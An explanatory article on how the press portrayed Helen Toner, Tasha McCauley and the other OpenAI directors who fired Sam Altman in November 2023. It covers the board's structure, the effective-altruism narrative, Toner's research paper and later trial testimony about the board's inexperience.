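# How the press portrayed the ousted OpenAI directors, and the criticism that the coverage was sexist

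## The directors, the firing and who was left on the board

On 17 November 2023 the board of OpenAI, the San Francisco company that makes ChatGPT, dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman. Within five days the board had agreed to take him back. Under the same agreement the board's only two women, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, left it, and the new board consisted of three men. Commentators have argued since about how the press portrayed the two women, and some have called the portrayal sexist. Much of that argument depends on the kind of board this was and who sat on it.

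### A charity in control of a company

OpenAI's founders started it as a nonprofit in 2015 to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI system that can match or exceed people at all economically valuable thinking. According to *OpenAI's alignment problem*, a Platformer newsletter article from the week of the firing, they chose the nonprofit form after considering a government project, which they thought had no chance, and then an ordinary start-up, which would have put the technology in the hands of a single profit-seeking company.

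Donations could not pay for the computing power that large AI models need, so in March 2019 OpenAI (2019) announced a for-profit subsidiary, OpenAI LP, which could offer stakes to investors and staff. Their returns were capped, at 100 times the investment for the first investors, and anything above the cap belonged to the nonprofit. The nonprofit's board controlled the new company. Every investor and employee signed an agreement accepting that the company's duty to its Charter, a published statement of principles, came first, even if they lost their whole stake.

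Three scholars of nonprofit law, Aprill, Chan Loui and Horwitz (2024), explain in *The Untold Nonprofit Story of OpenAI* that the nonprofit owned a small management company, which was the general partner of OpenAI LP, with the power to run it. The management company also managed a further subsidiary, OpenAI LLC, in which Microsoft held a minority stake. Whoever controlled the nonprofit board therefore controlled everything beneath it. Microsoft had invested $13 billion by the time of the firing (Robison, 2023, *Sam Altman is out as OpenAI CEO*), but it had no seat on the board and no vote on who ran the company. The subsidiary's operating agreement included a warning to investors to think of their money "in the spirit of a donation". Another clause, which the campaign Not For Private Gain has quoted in opposing later changes to the structure, provided that the duty to the mission and the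 Charter "take precedence over any obligation to generate a profit".

In an ordinary company, the shareholders elect the directors and can replace them. A nonprofit has no owners, and its directors owe their duty to its purpose. David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School, explained this to a jury in May 2026, in Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman and OpenAI. He testified that a nonprofit's board oversees the organisation's managers rather than managing it directly, and that one of the board's most important tasks is to choose and evaluate the chief executive. The directors may properly dismiss a chief executive if they conclude that he or she is not advancing the mission (The Mendocino Voice, 2026). Schizer's testimony calls for some caution because Musk's lawyers were paying him $1,500 an hour, but Aprill, Chan Loui and Horwitz describe the directors' duty in much the same way.

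OpenAI had also tried to keep financial interests from influencing the directors' decisions. Only a minority of directors could hold a financial stake at one time, and only those without a stake could vote on decisions where the interests of investors and the mission might conflict. The bylaws let a majority of directors remove any other director by written consent, without notice or a formal meeting, so four of the six directors could dismiss Altman without anyone else's permission.

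### Six directors, down from nine

Three of the six directors worked for OpenAI and had helped found it. Altman was chief executive and had sat on the board from the beginning. Greg Brockman was the company's president and chaired the board. Ilya Sutskever, its chief scientist, was one of the leading researchers in deep learning, the technique behind modern AI. The other three were independent directors, who were not employees and held no equity in the company.

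Adam D'Angelo, the chief executive of the question-and-answer site Quora and a former chief technology officer of Facebook, joined the board in April 2018, two months after Musk left it. By 2023 D'Angelo was also building Poe, a chatbot platform that partly relied on OpenAI's models and partly competed with its products.

McCauley, a technology entrepreneur and AI educator, joined in November 2018. The day after the firing, Loeber pieced together the board's history from tax filings and archived web pages in *A Timeline of the OpenAI Board*, but found no record of how McCauley was appointed. She and Toner both sat on the advisory board of the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation founded in Britain.

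Toner's route is much better documented. She studied chemical engineering in Melbourne and later took a master's degree in security studies at Georgetown University. In between, she advised on AI policy at Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, and spent nine months in Beijing, where she learned Chinese and researched AI and defence. In 2019 she became director of strategy at Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a think tank that Open Philanthropy had paid to set up.

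Toner's seat on the board was also connected to Open Philanthropy. Holden Karnofsky, one of its founders, became a director of OpenAI in March 2017, when Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI $30 million. He stepped down in 2021 because his wife was helping to start Anthropic, a rival AI company, and he invited Toner to succeed him. When OpenAI (2021) announced the appointment that September, Altman praised her grasp of the global AI landscape and her "emphasis on safety", which he called critical to the company's mission.

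At the start of 2023 the board had nine members. Reid Hoffman, a co-founder of LinkedIn, left in January, citing possible conflicts with his investments. Shivon Zilis, an executive at Musk's brain-implant company Neuralink, resigned in March without a public explanation, leaving Toner and McCauley as the only women. Will Hurd, a former Republican congressman whom OpenAI (2021) had recruited for his knowledge of public policy, left in July to run for president. None of the three was replaced. The directors had been quarrelling for more than a year, partly over who should fill vacancies, according to New York Times reporting cited in Willison's *Before Altman’s Ouster, OpenAI’s Board Was Divided and Feuding*.

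Dismissing Altman would have taken five votes on a board of nine, but it took only four on a board of six. Toner, McCauley, D'Angelo and Sutskever provided exactly four. Loeber suspected that the firing would have been less likely if even one of the three departed directors had stayed. Four votes would still have carried a board of seven, though not one of eight, but a seventh director might have changed a colleague's mind or warned Altman. Because all four votes were needed, Toner and McCauley could not have removed Altman without both D'Angelo and Sutskever.

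### Effective altruism and its reputation in 2023

Open Philanthropy is part of effective altruism (EA), a movement whose members use evidence and argument to decide how to do the most good. Many give to global health, while others prioritize the danger that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe. EA groups were funding research on that danger well before ChatGPT existed. Platformer pointed out that Toner and McCauley had both worked in the movement. Altman almost certainly knew this, since he had shared a board with one of Open Philanthropy's founders for four years.

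By November 2023, however, the EA label had become a liability. Sam Bankman-Fried, one of the movement's best-known adherents, had founded the cryptocurrency exchange FTX and said he was getting rich in order to give the money away. FTX collapsed in November 2022. On 2 November 2023, fifteen days before the firing, a New York jury convicted him of a fraud that had cost customers billions of dollars. The verdict hurt adherents with no connection to FTX, because his conduct looked to many outsiders like the movement's reasoning taken too far. If money will do enough good, how one gets it may start to seem unimportant. Platformer accepted that EA could create harmful incentives at that extreme, but described the ordinary member's aim as a more rigorous kind of philanthropy.

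The Wall Street Journal reported that two days before the firing, OpenAI executives were discussing on an internal channel their fear that the press would portray the company as "a bunch of effective altruists". One of them wrote that OpenAI needed to show more independence from the movement. Sutskever was a member of that channel.

### The five days

Axios' *OpenAI chaos* (2023) is a day-by-day record of the week, and other reports fill in the detail.

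- Thursday 16 November: The board lined up Mira Murati, OpenAI's chief technology officer, as interim chief executive. That night one of the company's co-founders texted Altman and asked him to join a video call the next day.
- Friday 17 November: At noon Altman joined the call and found every director there except Brockman. Sutskever told him that he was fired. Brockman then learned in a separate call that he had lost his own board seat, although the directors wanted him to stay on as an employee, and he quit that evening. His account of the two calls is in O'Brien (2023), in *OpenAI’s ex-chairman accuses board of going rogue in firing Altman*. In the public announcement, OpenAI (2023) gave as the reason that Altman "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board". The directors offered no examples. Microsoft heard the news about a minute before everyone else.
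- Saturday 18 November: Brad Lightcap, the chief operating officer, told staff in a memo that the decision had nothing to do with malfeasance, and blamed a breakdown in communication between Altman and the board.
- Sunday 19 November: Altman and Brockman went to OpenAI's offices to negotiate a return. The talks failed. Murati had by then taken Altman's side, and overnight the board replaced her with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the video-streaming site Twitch. Within hours Microsoft announced that it was hiring Altman and Brockman to run a new research unit.
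- Monday 20 November: More than 95 per cent of OpenAI's employees, eventually 745 of about 770, signed a letter threatening to leave unless the directors resigned and Altman and Brockman came back. Sutskever signed it too, and wrote publicly that he deeply regretted his part in the firing.
- Tuesday 21 November: Shortly after ten in the evening OpenAI announced a deal in principle for Altman's return under a new board. Shear, who had threatened to resign unless the directors showed him evidence of wrongdoing, according to *The CEO Is O̶u̶t̶ In*, said that he was "deeply pleased" with the outcome.

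The directors had the legal power to dismiss Altman, but they still lost the dispute. Investors had no vote, but Microsoft supplied the company's computing power and could offer its staff jobs. The staff could quit, and many of them had a financial interest in a business that a planned share sale would have valued at $80 billion or more. Aprill, Chan Loui and Horwitz remark that the employees' letter might have carried more weight if its signatories had not stood to gain from that valuation. The directors' silence did not help them either. Their later accounts, some given under oath, centre on whether they could trust what Altman told them, but almost nobody outside the board heard such an account that week.

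### Who stayed and who left

The deal for Altman's return created an interim board of three men. Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of Salesforce who had chaired Twitter's board, became its chair. Larry Summers, a former US Treasury Secretary and president of Harvard, joined him, and D'Angelo stayed. When the deal became public, D'Angelo was the only previous director with a confirmed seat, and Fortune (2023) reported that negotiations over McCauley, Toner and Sutskever were continuing. By 29 November, when OpenAI formally reinstated Altman and gave Microsoft a non-voting observer's seat, those three had left the board. McCauley and Toner resigned after the deal.

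Altman returned as chief executive but not as a director. He regained his board seat in March 2024, when OpenAI announced that the law firm WilmerHale had finished reviewing the events and that the board had full confidence in him. New directors joined at the same time, and the board's interim period ended. The nonprofit has since become the OpenAI Foundation, and the company below it has become a public benefit corporation, a for-profit form with a stated social mission. Altman and D'Angelo are still directors of the foundation, according to OpenAI's *Our structure*.

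Four directors voted for the firing. D'Angelo stayed on the board, while Sutskever lost his seat but kept his job at OpenAI. Toner and McCauley also lost their seats and, like D'Angelo, were outside directors with no job at the company.

| Director | Vote on the firing | Board seat after the deal | Job at OpenAI after the deal | Tie to OpenAI at the end of November 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sam Altman | Subject of the vote | Lost; regained in March 2024 | Chief executive | Employee |
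| Greg Brockman | Absent | Lost | President | Employee |
| Ilya Sutskever | For | Lost | Stayed until May 2024 | Employee |
| Adam D'Angelo | For | Kept | Never had one | Director |
| Tasha McCauley | For | Lost | Never had one | None |
| Helen Toner | For | Lost | Never had one | None |

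## The view that the directors acted on effective-altruist ideology

The directors accused Altman of a lack of candour but gave no examples, so reporters had to look for a motive. Many settled on effective altruism. In these accounts, Toner, McCauley and their colleagues feared that advanced AI could wipe out humanity, decided that Altman was building it too fast, and used the legal powers of a charity to stop him.

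### The case for an ideological firing

In November 2023 it was reasonable to suspect that the directors had acted on effective-altruist ideology. Toner had worked for Open Philanthropy and had taken over her board seat from one of its founders. Open Philanthropy was worried about AI catastrophes and presumably wanted some influence over how OpenAI handled the danger.

EA reasoning could also lead someone to accept a large commercial loss. Many adherents compare choices by their expected value, which they calculate by multiplying the value of each possible outcome by its probability and adding the results. Suppose that slowing OpenAI down would cut the chance of human extinction by a tenth of a percentage point. With eight billion people alive, that would save eight million lives in expectation, before counting anyone not yet born. A share sale at an $86 billion valuation would matter little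 by comparison. Someone who accepted these premises could consider it a duty to fire even an honest chief executive, but nobody has shown that any director made such a calculation.

Some of the directors' actions that weekend seemed to fit this view. Hours after the firing, OpenAI's executives confronted them on a video call, and Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, told them that they were endangering the company and so violating their responsibilities. According to three people on the call who spoke to the New York Times, Toner replied that the board's mission was to ensure that AGI benefits humanity, and that even the company's destruction could be consistent with it. Shear, whom the directors then chose as interim chief executive, had said in September that he would slow AI development from a ten to a two. Lightcap had also ruled out malfeasance, the most obvious alternative explanation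 for the firing, in a memo to staff.

### How the press made the case

The Daily Beast's opinion piece *How AI Doomerism Caused OpenAI’s Sam Altman Firing Fiasco* took this reasoning furthest. "Doomerism" is a mocking word for the belief that AI will probably destroy humanity. The article dismissed the complaint about candour as a pretext and concluded that "a tiny group of doomsayers hijacked OpenAI". Its evidence was Toner's and McCauley's positions in EA organisations, some alarming remarks by Shear, and a story in The Atlantic that Sutskever had commissioned and burned a wooden effigy of an "unaligned" AI, meaning one that does not pursue human objectives.

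Most of these details are accurate, as far as anyone has shown, but they don't support such a broad conclusion. The article said that every remaining director had links to EA but never mentioned D'Angelo, who cast one of the four votes. Shear wasn't a director and had no part in the decision. The article concluded by elimination that the directors' motive was ideological, since there was no malfeasance. But the memo that ruled out malfeasance also attributed the decision to a breakdown in communication.

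In its weakest passage, the Daily Beast piece brought up Georgetown University's financial links with the Chinese Communist Party and suggested that Toner probably wasn't worried about them. It based this on a June 2023 *Foreign Affairs* article in which she had argued that regulation would not make the United States lose its lead in AI, because people were overstating China's abilities. That is an ordinary position in a policy debate. The piece offered no evidence that Chinese money had influenced Toner, or that China had anything to do with the firing.

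Semafor, a news start-up, reported that the AI industry was turning against effective altruism, and blamed the botched firing partly on the movement's insularity. It counted three directors with "deep ties" to EA and described Sutskever as generally sympathetic. It also interviewed Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who has put millions into EA-linked nonprofits and AI companies. Tallinn said the crisis had exposed "the fragility of voluntary EA-motivated governance schemes" and that the world should not rely on them to work as intended. Semafor presented this as a prominent backer having second thoughts about the philosophy. His words could also mean only that a board with a safety mission and no means of enforcing it will lose to a popular chief executive, which someone could believe while remaining as worried about AI as before.

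The best-known headline on this theme was the Wall Street Journal's *How a Fervent Belief Split Silicon Valley* (McMillan and Seetharaman, 2023). The belief was effective altruism, which, according to the rest of the headline, had "fueled the blowup at OpenAI". "Fueled" is more careful than "hijacked" because it leaves room for other causes, but it is still a causal claim, and "fervent" suggests a religious sect. Vinod Khosla, whose firm had invested in OpenAI, made the religious comparison explicit in *OpenAI’s Board Set Back the Promise of Artificial Intelligence*, where he wrote of the directors' "religion" of effective altruism.

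Fortune compared OpenAI with FTX. Roberts (2023), in *OpenAI’s crackup is another black eye for effective altruism*, began with the coincidence that two start-ups founded by men named Sam had fallen into crisis in successive Novembers. Roberts was more cautious than the headline, calling the situation at OpenAI "more complicated" and writing that at least two directors had ties to the movement but that it was hard to know how much EA had contributed. Roberts also wrote that it was unclear whether Sutskever was an effective altruist, though he seemed to have a taste for "cult-like behavior". The angriest line came from Brian Armstrong, chief executive of the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase, who said that if this was really a coup by EA, AI-safety people and "decels" (slang for people who want to slow technology down), the board had "torched" $80 billion of value.

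A more basic problem with the FTX comparison is that Bankman-Fried was the chief executive of FTX and almost nobody could restrain him, while at OpenAI the people with EA ties were trying to restrain the chief executive. In Obsolete's *Is Effective Altruism Really to Blame for the OpenAI Debacle?*, the journalist Garrison Lovely called the two situations almost inverted and recalled a 2018 episode that is a closer match. Early employees of Bankman-Fried's trading firm, Alameda Research, some of them effective altruists, tried to force him out because they thought he was dishonest and reckless. They failed and resigned together. Roberts also thought that the ideals professed at FTX had been a cover for theft, whereas OpenAI's directors were accused of acting on ideals they sincerely held.

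Lovely also noted that Bankman-Fried had once been Semafor's largest outside investor, contributing $10 million of the $25 million it raised before its launch. Semafor's article disclosed that he had backed a prediction market popular with effective altruists, but not that he had backed Semafor. It should have told readers about his investment, though the omission doesn't make the reporting wrong.

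### Which directors were effective altruists

Journalists were asking about the board's connections to effective altruism (EA) before the firing. Days before it, VentureBeat published an article on the directors' power to decide when OpenAI has built AGI. An OpenAI spokesperson told the site that no board member was an effective altruist. Fanatical Futurist's *OpenAI’s board will decide when humanity has reached AGI* (2023) includes more of the statement, in which the spokesperson added that the outside directors' dealings with the EA community concerned AI safety, or served "to offer the perspective of someone not closely involved in the group".

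Within about a week, OpenAI had said that none of its board members were effective altruists and Semafor had reported that three directors had deep ties to the movement, but neither number matches the record.

Gizmodo's *Magic Intelligence in the Sky*, also written before the firing, ridiculed the denial. It cited Toner's 2020 post on an EA website about staying motivated when the world's problems feel like one's own responsibility, and McCauley's seat on the board of Effective Ventures, the charity behind the Centre for Effective Altruism. The Daily Beast added that Toner had given several talks at EA conferences. According to DailyAI's *Harry Potter and the Effective Altruists running OpenAI* (2023), a less reliable source, she had once led the movement's Melbourne group.

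Semafor's evidence on D'Angelo was much thinner. He had worked at Facebook with Dustin Moskovitz, the billionaire who funds Open Philanthropy, and he sat on the board of Moskovitz's software company, Asana. Semafor also wrote, without giving links, that he had repeatedly voiced EA's concerns about AI. Lovely asked several long-standing effective altruists about D'Angelo, and none considered him one. Lovely also searched for the directors' names on the EA Forum, the movement's main discussion site.

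| Director | Documented ties to EA or its funders | Mentions on the EA Forum, as counted in Obsolete |
|---|---|---|
| Helen Toner | Worked at Open Philanthropy; spoke at EA conferences; wrote for an EA website; reportedly led EA Melbourne; advisory board of the Centre for the Governance of AI; employed by a think tank that Open Philanthropy paid to set up | 87 |
| Tasha McCauley | Board of Effective Ventures in Britain; advisory board of the Centre for the Governance of AI | 24 |
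| Adam D'Angelo | Former colleague of Moskovitz; board of Asana | 0 |
| Ilya Sutskever | None reported | Not counted |

Forum mentions are a crude measure of ties to effective altruism, because people can discuss someone who has never joined the movement. Still, a director with deep ties would probably have been mentioned at least once.

The spokesperson's statement was misleading about McCauley. She helped govern one of effective altruism's central charities, which is hard to reconcile with "not closely involved". Obsolete was blunter and called the denial false. The statement may have been true in the sense that no director called themselves an effective altruist, because the movement has no membership roll and people who work in its organisations often decline the label. OpenAI also had a reason to deny the connection, since its executives were worried about the EA label that same week.

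The defensible number is two: Toner and McCauley, the board's only women.

### Toner's paper and the charge of sabotage

Proponents of the ideological account had a document to cite after the New York Times reported that Altman and Toner had quarrelled over a research paper. Toner had written it with two colleagues at Georgetown, and it compared OpenAI unfavourably with Anthropic. To a suspicious reader, her praise of Anthropic looked bad because she had inherited her board seat from Karnofsky, whose wife had helped to start that company.

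The paper itself, *Decoding Intentions* (2023), by Imbrie, Daniels and Toner, is about how governments can tell whether other governments and companies mean what they say about AI. Talk is cheap, so the authors looked at "costly signals", which are statements or actions that will cost the sender something if it fails to follow through. The summary published by CSET, Toner's think tank, lists four mechanisms:

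- Tying hands: a public commitment that would be embarrassing to break, such as a published AI policy.
- Sunk costs: a price built in from the start, such as a licensing requirement.
- Installment costs: a price the sender goes on paying later, such as repeated verification.
- Reducible costs: a price the sender pays up front but may recover over time, such as investment in models that are easier to interpret.

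Three case studies follow, on military AI, governments' promises to use AI democratically, and companies that release large language models. The third mentions OpenAI and Anthropic.

The paper's example for OpenAI was the GPT-4 "system card", a document describing the model's risks. The paper said that researchers had received the card well, but that it had done less to persuade a wider audience of OpenAI's commitment to safety, because the release of ChatGPT four months earlier had overshadowed it. ChatGPT had set off a scramble among competitors, and Google had created a "green lane" to speed products through its safety and ethics reviews. The paper compared this with the race to the bottom that OpenAI had said it wanted to avoid. It also listed other people's complaints about OpenAI, over copyright, the working conditions of data labellers, and how easily users could get round the models'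 restrictions.

"Decoding Intentions" judged Anthropic more favorably. Anthropic had held back its chatbot, Claude, until another company released something comparable, and had given up possible revenue as a result. The paper classed this as an installment cost and argued that it made Anthropic's promises more believable. The sentence that caused the trouble said Anthropic had shown its willingness to avoid "exactly the kind of frantic corner-cutting" that ChatGPT's release appeared to have prompted.

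The paper, which an OpenAI director co-wrote, criticised the company but did not accuse it of bad faith. It described ChatGPT as a research preview that OpenAI had expected to attract little notice, and argued that actions nobody intended as signals can drown out deliberate ones. Some coverage misreported the paper. The Decoder's *Sam Altman's short-lived ouster from OpenAI was boardroom power struggle* said that the paper accused OpenAI of deliberately fuelling hype, and that Anthropic had chosen not to commercialise its technology, when the paper had described only a delay.

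Altman met Toner about the paper a few weeks before the firing. In an email to colleagues, seen by the New York Times, he wrote that he had reprimanded her and that the paper was dangerous to OpenAI while the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer-protection regulator, was investigating the company's use of data. "Any amount of criticism from a board member carries a lot of weight," he added. Toner defended the paper as academic work about how hard it is for the public to understand the intentions of countries and companies developing AI. According to people familiar with the matter, she also told the board that she had not expected many people to read it and wished she had phrased parts of it better.

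Altman had a point, because outsiders don't separate Toner's research from her role as a director, and a regulator could have quoted her against the company. Many boards would expect a director to warn them before publishing such a comparison. But sabotage implies an intention to do damage, and someone with that intention would be unlikely to rely on a few pages in the last case study of a paper on signalling theory.

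Toner's remark about the company's destruction is the other evidence offered for sabotage, and a later summary exaggerated it. The New York Times reported that an executive told the directors they were failing in their duty, and that she replied that the company's destruction could be consistent with the mission. Al-Sibai summarised the report for Futurism in *OpenAI’s Board Was Apparently Seething With Rage Before Sacking Altman*, and wrote that Toner had said destroying OpenAI would serve the mission better than having Altman back. The Times also reported that the directors thought OpenAI would be stronger without him, which is hard to reconcile with an intent to wreck it.

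The other directors cared more about what Altman did next than about the paper. According to The Decoder's summary of Charles Duhigg's account in The New Yorker, Altman spoke to directors one at a time about replacing Toner and misrepresented some of them as supporting the idea, which they discovered when they compared notes. Altman conceded that he had been "ham-fisted" but denied manipulating anyone, and regarded the discussions as normal boardroom debate.

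The size of the board may explain why Altman went to such trouble. Removing a director took four votes out of six. If Altman could count on Brockman and Sutskever, he still needed McCauley or D'Angelo. With Toner gone, the three employees would have been a majority of five and could have chosen her replacement. Gwern, a pseudonymous essayist whom Willison (2023) quoted on the day after the deal, argued that this was the purpose of the quarrel, and that Altman had used "an inoffensive page in a paper no one read" as a pretext. Gwern was guessing at Altman's intentions, but the arithmetic is right if Sutskever was on his side.

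In a May 2024 podcast interview, *What really went down at OpenAI and the future of regulation*, Toner said that the press had "way overplayed" the paper and that its substance had nothing to do with the firing. She said the paper mattered because, after it came out, Altman started lying to other directors to try to push her off the board. By then, in late October, she said, the directors were already talking seriously about firing him. If she is right about the timing, the quarrel may have hastened the move against Altman but cannot have started it.

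### Ties, beliefs and motives

Much of the coverage treated three separate claims as one: that directors had ties to effective altruism, that they held its views on the dangers of AI, and that they fired Altman because of those views. The posts Toner and McCauley held establish only the first claim.

Far more people shared the directors' concern about AI risk than had ties to effective altruism. In May 2023 hundreds of researchers and executives, including D'Angelo and Altman, signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Lovely asked whether Alan Turing and Stephen Hawking, who both worried about superintelligent machines, should also count as sympathetic to EA. Even The Daily Beast acknowledged that Altman shared some of the concern. Because both sides held this belief, it cannot by itself explain the firing. The ideological account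 therefore needs a more specific disagreement, usually about the speed of development.

Toner rejected this view when she left the board, writing that the directors "were not motivated by a desire to slow down OpenAI's work" (Fortune, 2023). The effective-altruist label was hurting her reputation, so she had good reason to deny it, and her word alone doesn't settle the question. But the complaints she later described were consistent with her denial. The AI researcher and critic Gary Marcus reviewed them in *Disturbing and misleading efforts to defame Helen Toner through misdirection* and found that they were mainly about trust. For instance, she complained that the board learned of ChatGPT's release from Twitter, not that the technology was an imminent threat to people's lives.

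The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz went further in *OpenAI #12* in 2025, calling the effective-altruist explanation a false narrative spread by Altman's allies and opponents of AI safety. Mowshowitz is alarmed about AI and so has a side in this, but he relied on an investigation by Keach Hagey of the Wall Street Journal. Hagey traced the firing to complaints about Altman's honesty and management, many of them from Murati and Sutskever. She also described a dinner at which the investor Peter Thiel warned Altman that effective altruists had taken over OpenAI, so the idea was also reaching Altman from outside the newspapers. Altman's allies can't have invented the claim that the directors had ties to effective altruism, since VentureBeat and Gizmodo had published it before the firing.

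Questions of trust and safety also overlapped. One of Toner's complaints was that Altman had several times given the board inaccurate information about OpenAI's safety processes. A director who thinks AI could cause a catastrophe will take that more seriously than one who thinks of it as ordinary software. Her beliefs may well have made her less willing to tolerate Altman's alleged dishonesty, without being the reason she wanted him removed.

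The ideological explanation also has to account for the two men who voted to remove Altman. D'Angelo ran a technology company, and Sutskever had worked with Altman for eight years. Lovely asked, somewhat sarcastically, whether the two effective altruists were supposed to have infected them. Nobody has documented that either man belonged to the movement, and the removal needed both their votes.

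## The view that the directors were inexperienced and naive

Critics of OpenAI's directors often called them both ideologues and amateurs. The directors could have been amateurs without being ideologues, since a board with good reasons to fire a chief executive can still handle the firing badly. The charge of amateurism also has better evidence behind it, including sworn testimony from one of the four directors who voted for the firing.

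### Khosla and the "fancy titles"

Vinod Khosla made both complaints in an op-ed for The Information, published while Altman was still out of his job. He argued that the wrong board can damage a company and that "fancy titles" can create "a false sense of understanding of the complex process of entrepreneurial innovation", giving Toner's full Georgetown title as his example. He thought that the best companies follow their founders' vision, and that the benefits of good founders far outweigh the risks of bad ones.

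Khosla, who called himself OpenAI's first venture investor, had a lot of money at stake. According to Fortune's *OpenAI's original VC bet*, he had put in $50 million, twice as much as any other initial investment he had made in 40 years.

He still had a point about Toner, whose career had been in research, policy and grant-making. Someone who had built a start-up might have foreseen how employees would react to losing a founder shortly before a share sale that could make many of them rich. But the criticism doesn't fit the three directors who voted with her. D'Angelo ran Quora, McCauley was a technology entrepreneur, and Sutskever had helped found OpenAI. Khosla's advice to trust founders is also little help when two founders disagree about whether one of them should run their company.

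### How the directors carried out the firing

In the announcement of 17 November, which Neuron Makers quotes, OpenAI attributed Altman's departure to "a deliberative review process by the board". Later testimony makes that description hard to defend. In May 2026 the jury in Musk's lawsuit watched Toner's recorded deposition. Field and Lopatto (2026) report in *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman’s battle*, The Verge's live blog of the trial, that the directors had not let Altman or Brockman give their side of the story, pulled their personnel files, or sought input from Microsoft or any other investor.

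Much of the directors' evidence was second-hand. At the independent directors' request, Sutskever had sent them a 52-page memo accusing Altman of lying to his executives and setting them against each other. According to the *Ilya Sutskever deposition transcript*, from October 2025, most of the screenshots in the memo came from Murati, as did his claims about why Altman and Brockman had left earlier jobs, which he did not check with anyone else. When OpenAI's lawyer asked why he had not spoken to the employees named in the memo, he replied, "It didn't occur to me." He had suggested in the memo that the directors might talk to some of them, but he never discussed doing so with his colleagues.

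None of this makes the memo false, and Sutskever testified that nothing he had learned since had changed his view, though he had learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge". The directors were about to dismiss an unusually popular chief executive, and a few interviews would have helped them work out which accusations they could prove.

The directors consulted so few people because Sutskever feared that if Altman heard about the discussions, he "would just find a way to make them disappear". Altman might have learned of a call to Microsoft or the personnel department the same day. The need for secrecy explains much of what the directors failed to do before noon on Friday, but not why they said so little afterwards, when Altman already knew.

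Altman testified that he warned the directors on the call that announcing the decision in a blog post would throw the company into chaos and was "a terrible way to execute it" (Lopatto and Field, 2026). They answered that it was too late to stop.

Zvi Mowshowitz, drawing on Keach Hagey's reporting, concluded that the directors kept quiet largely to protect Murati, who had supplied many of the complaints. But they didn't explain the firing to Murati either, though they were asking her to run the company. She and other executives then gave the directors 30 minutes to explain themselves or resign, or the executive team would quit, according to *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, a summary of an excerpt from Hagey's book.

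The directors also misjudged the staff. Sutskever testified that he had not expected employees "to feel strongly either way", but within three days nearly all of them had threatened to leave. This mistake is hard to blame on outsiders who didn't know the company, because Sutskever had worked there since it began.

### What reporters and executives said about the board's competence

Business reporters were calling the directors incompetent by the end of the week. *After being blindsided by Sam Altman firing, Satya Nadella vows OpenAI governance changes* (Jones, 2023) described the board as "comparatively small and inexperienced". Jones called the board's failure to win over investors a fumble but acknowledged that it had no duty to notify them. *Microsoft CEO Satya Nadella's response to the OpenAI board debacle* (MacLellan, 2023) described the directors as "massively bungling a CEO's firing".

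The governance experts MacLellan interviewed were more careful, saying they didn't have enough information to judge whether the board had been right to fire Altman. Several objected to the procedure, including holding a Friday-afternoon video call without the board's chair, Brockman. But the directors evidently left him out on purpose, since they were removing him as chair that same day.

Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, was restrained at first, telling Bloomberg on the Monday after the firing that "surprises are bad" and that Microsoft would want changes to OpenAI's governance. He was harsher at the trial in May 2026, where he called the episode "amateur city, as far as I was concerned" and said a director should have contacted him beforehand because Microsoft was OpenAI's largest investor and strategic partner, according to Courthouse News' *Microsoft CEO calls OpenAI ‘amateur city’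 in Musk-Altman feud*.

Nadella was not a neutral witness, because Musk had accused Microsoft of aiding OpenAI's alleged breach of charitable trust and Microsoft owned about 27 per cent of OpenAI, a stake worth just over $200 billion. The directors had no legal duty to warn him, and the fear that he would side with Altman proved correct.

Nadella's complaint about the lack of an explanation is harder to dismiss. He testified that he never got "a specific answer" when he asked why the board had fired Altman, the Financial Times reported in *Satya Nadella says the attempt to remove Sam Altman from OpenAI*. He also agreed that a lack of candour would be grounds for firing a chief executive. So the directors gave their most important business partner a reason he accepted in principle, but no example to support it.

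Murati's criticism carries more weight than Nadella's because she also had serious complaints about Altman. She testified that he had undermined her and pitted executives against each other. But she wanted him back during the crisis because she thought OpenAI was at "catastrophic risk of falling apart". She said the board "had not followed a process that could be trusted", according to The Verge's live blog (Robertson, Lopatto and Field, 2026). Brockman called the directors' actions "wrongly conceived, wrongly executed", but he had just lost his board seat in an eight-minute call.

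Sutskever went furthest in blaming inexperience. In his deposition he said the process was rushed "because the board was inexperienced". When OpenAI's lawyer asked in what, he answered, "In board matters." He repeated the point at the trial and added that the legal advice the directors had received "wasn't very good".

Sutskever has a financial interest in OpenAI. He told the court that his stake was worth about $7 billion, and he had said in the deposition that the company was probably paying his legal fees. But his criticism also reflects badly on him, since he wrote the memo, voted for the firing and delivered the news to Altman. That makes it more believable than the same criticism from Nadella or Brockman.

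OpenAI's lawyer also tried to get Sutskever to say that Toner and McCauley had been distant from the company. Sutskever recalled that both came to board meetings in person "from time to time", though he thought Toner had not come every time. He said they seemed to have "some familiarity" with OpenAI's operations, but he found it hard to assess. Their occasional in-person attendance is weak evidence of neglect, because a director who lives in another city can take part by video.

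### "Consistent with the mission"

Toner's remark that even the company's destruction could be consistent with its mission appeared to confirm that the directors were out of their depth. Sutskever testified that she was answering executives who had said OpenAI would be destroyed if Altman did not return, and that this would go against the mission. He thought she had told them "even more directly" that the company's destruction would not go against the mission.

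She was also under legal pressure. In her first interview after leaving the board, she said a company lawyer had warned her that the firing might cause OpenAI to collapse, and that she would breach her fiduciary duties (a director's legal obligations to the organisation) if she didn't resign at once. She called the warning an intimidation tactic (Robison, 2023, *One of the two female OpenAI board members replaced*).

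The remark was bound to sound reckless to a business reporter, because letting an ordinary company collapse is normally about the worst thing its directors can do to its shareholders. Toner had also just helped dismiss the chief executive without giving an example of what he had done wrong.

When a nonprofit owns a company, however, the company is a means to the nonprofit's purpose. Suppose that a medical charity owns a drug manufacturer and discovers that the manufacturer's best-selling drug is killing patients. The charity's directors should withdraw the drug even if the manufacturer goes bankrupt. OpenAI made a similar commitment in its Charter, writing that "our primary fiduciary duty is to humanity". It also wrote that it would consider its mission fulfilled if its work helped others to build safe and beneficial AGI, and promised to stop competing with a safety-conscious project that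 came close to building AGI first. OpenAI's founders had therefore accepted that they might one day have to put the mission ahead of the company's interests.

A practical argument also supports Toner's position. If the directors could never risk the company's collapse, employees or investors could overturn any decision by threatening to cause it. The board would still have had the legal power to fire Altman, but in practice it would have needed the consent of the people who depended on him.

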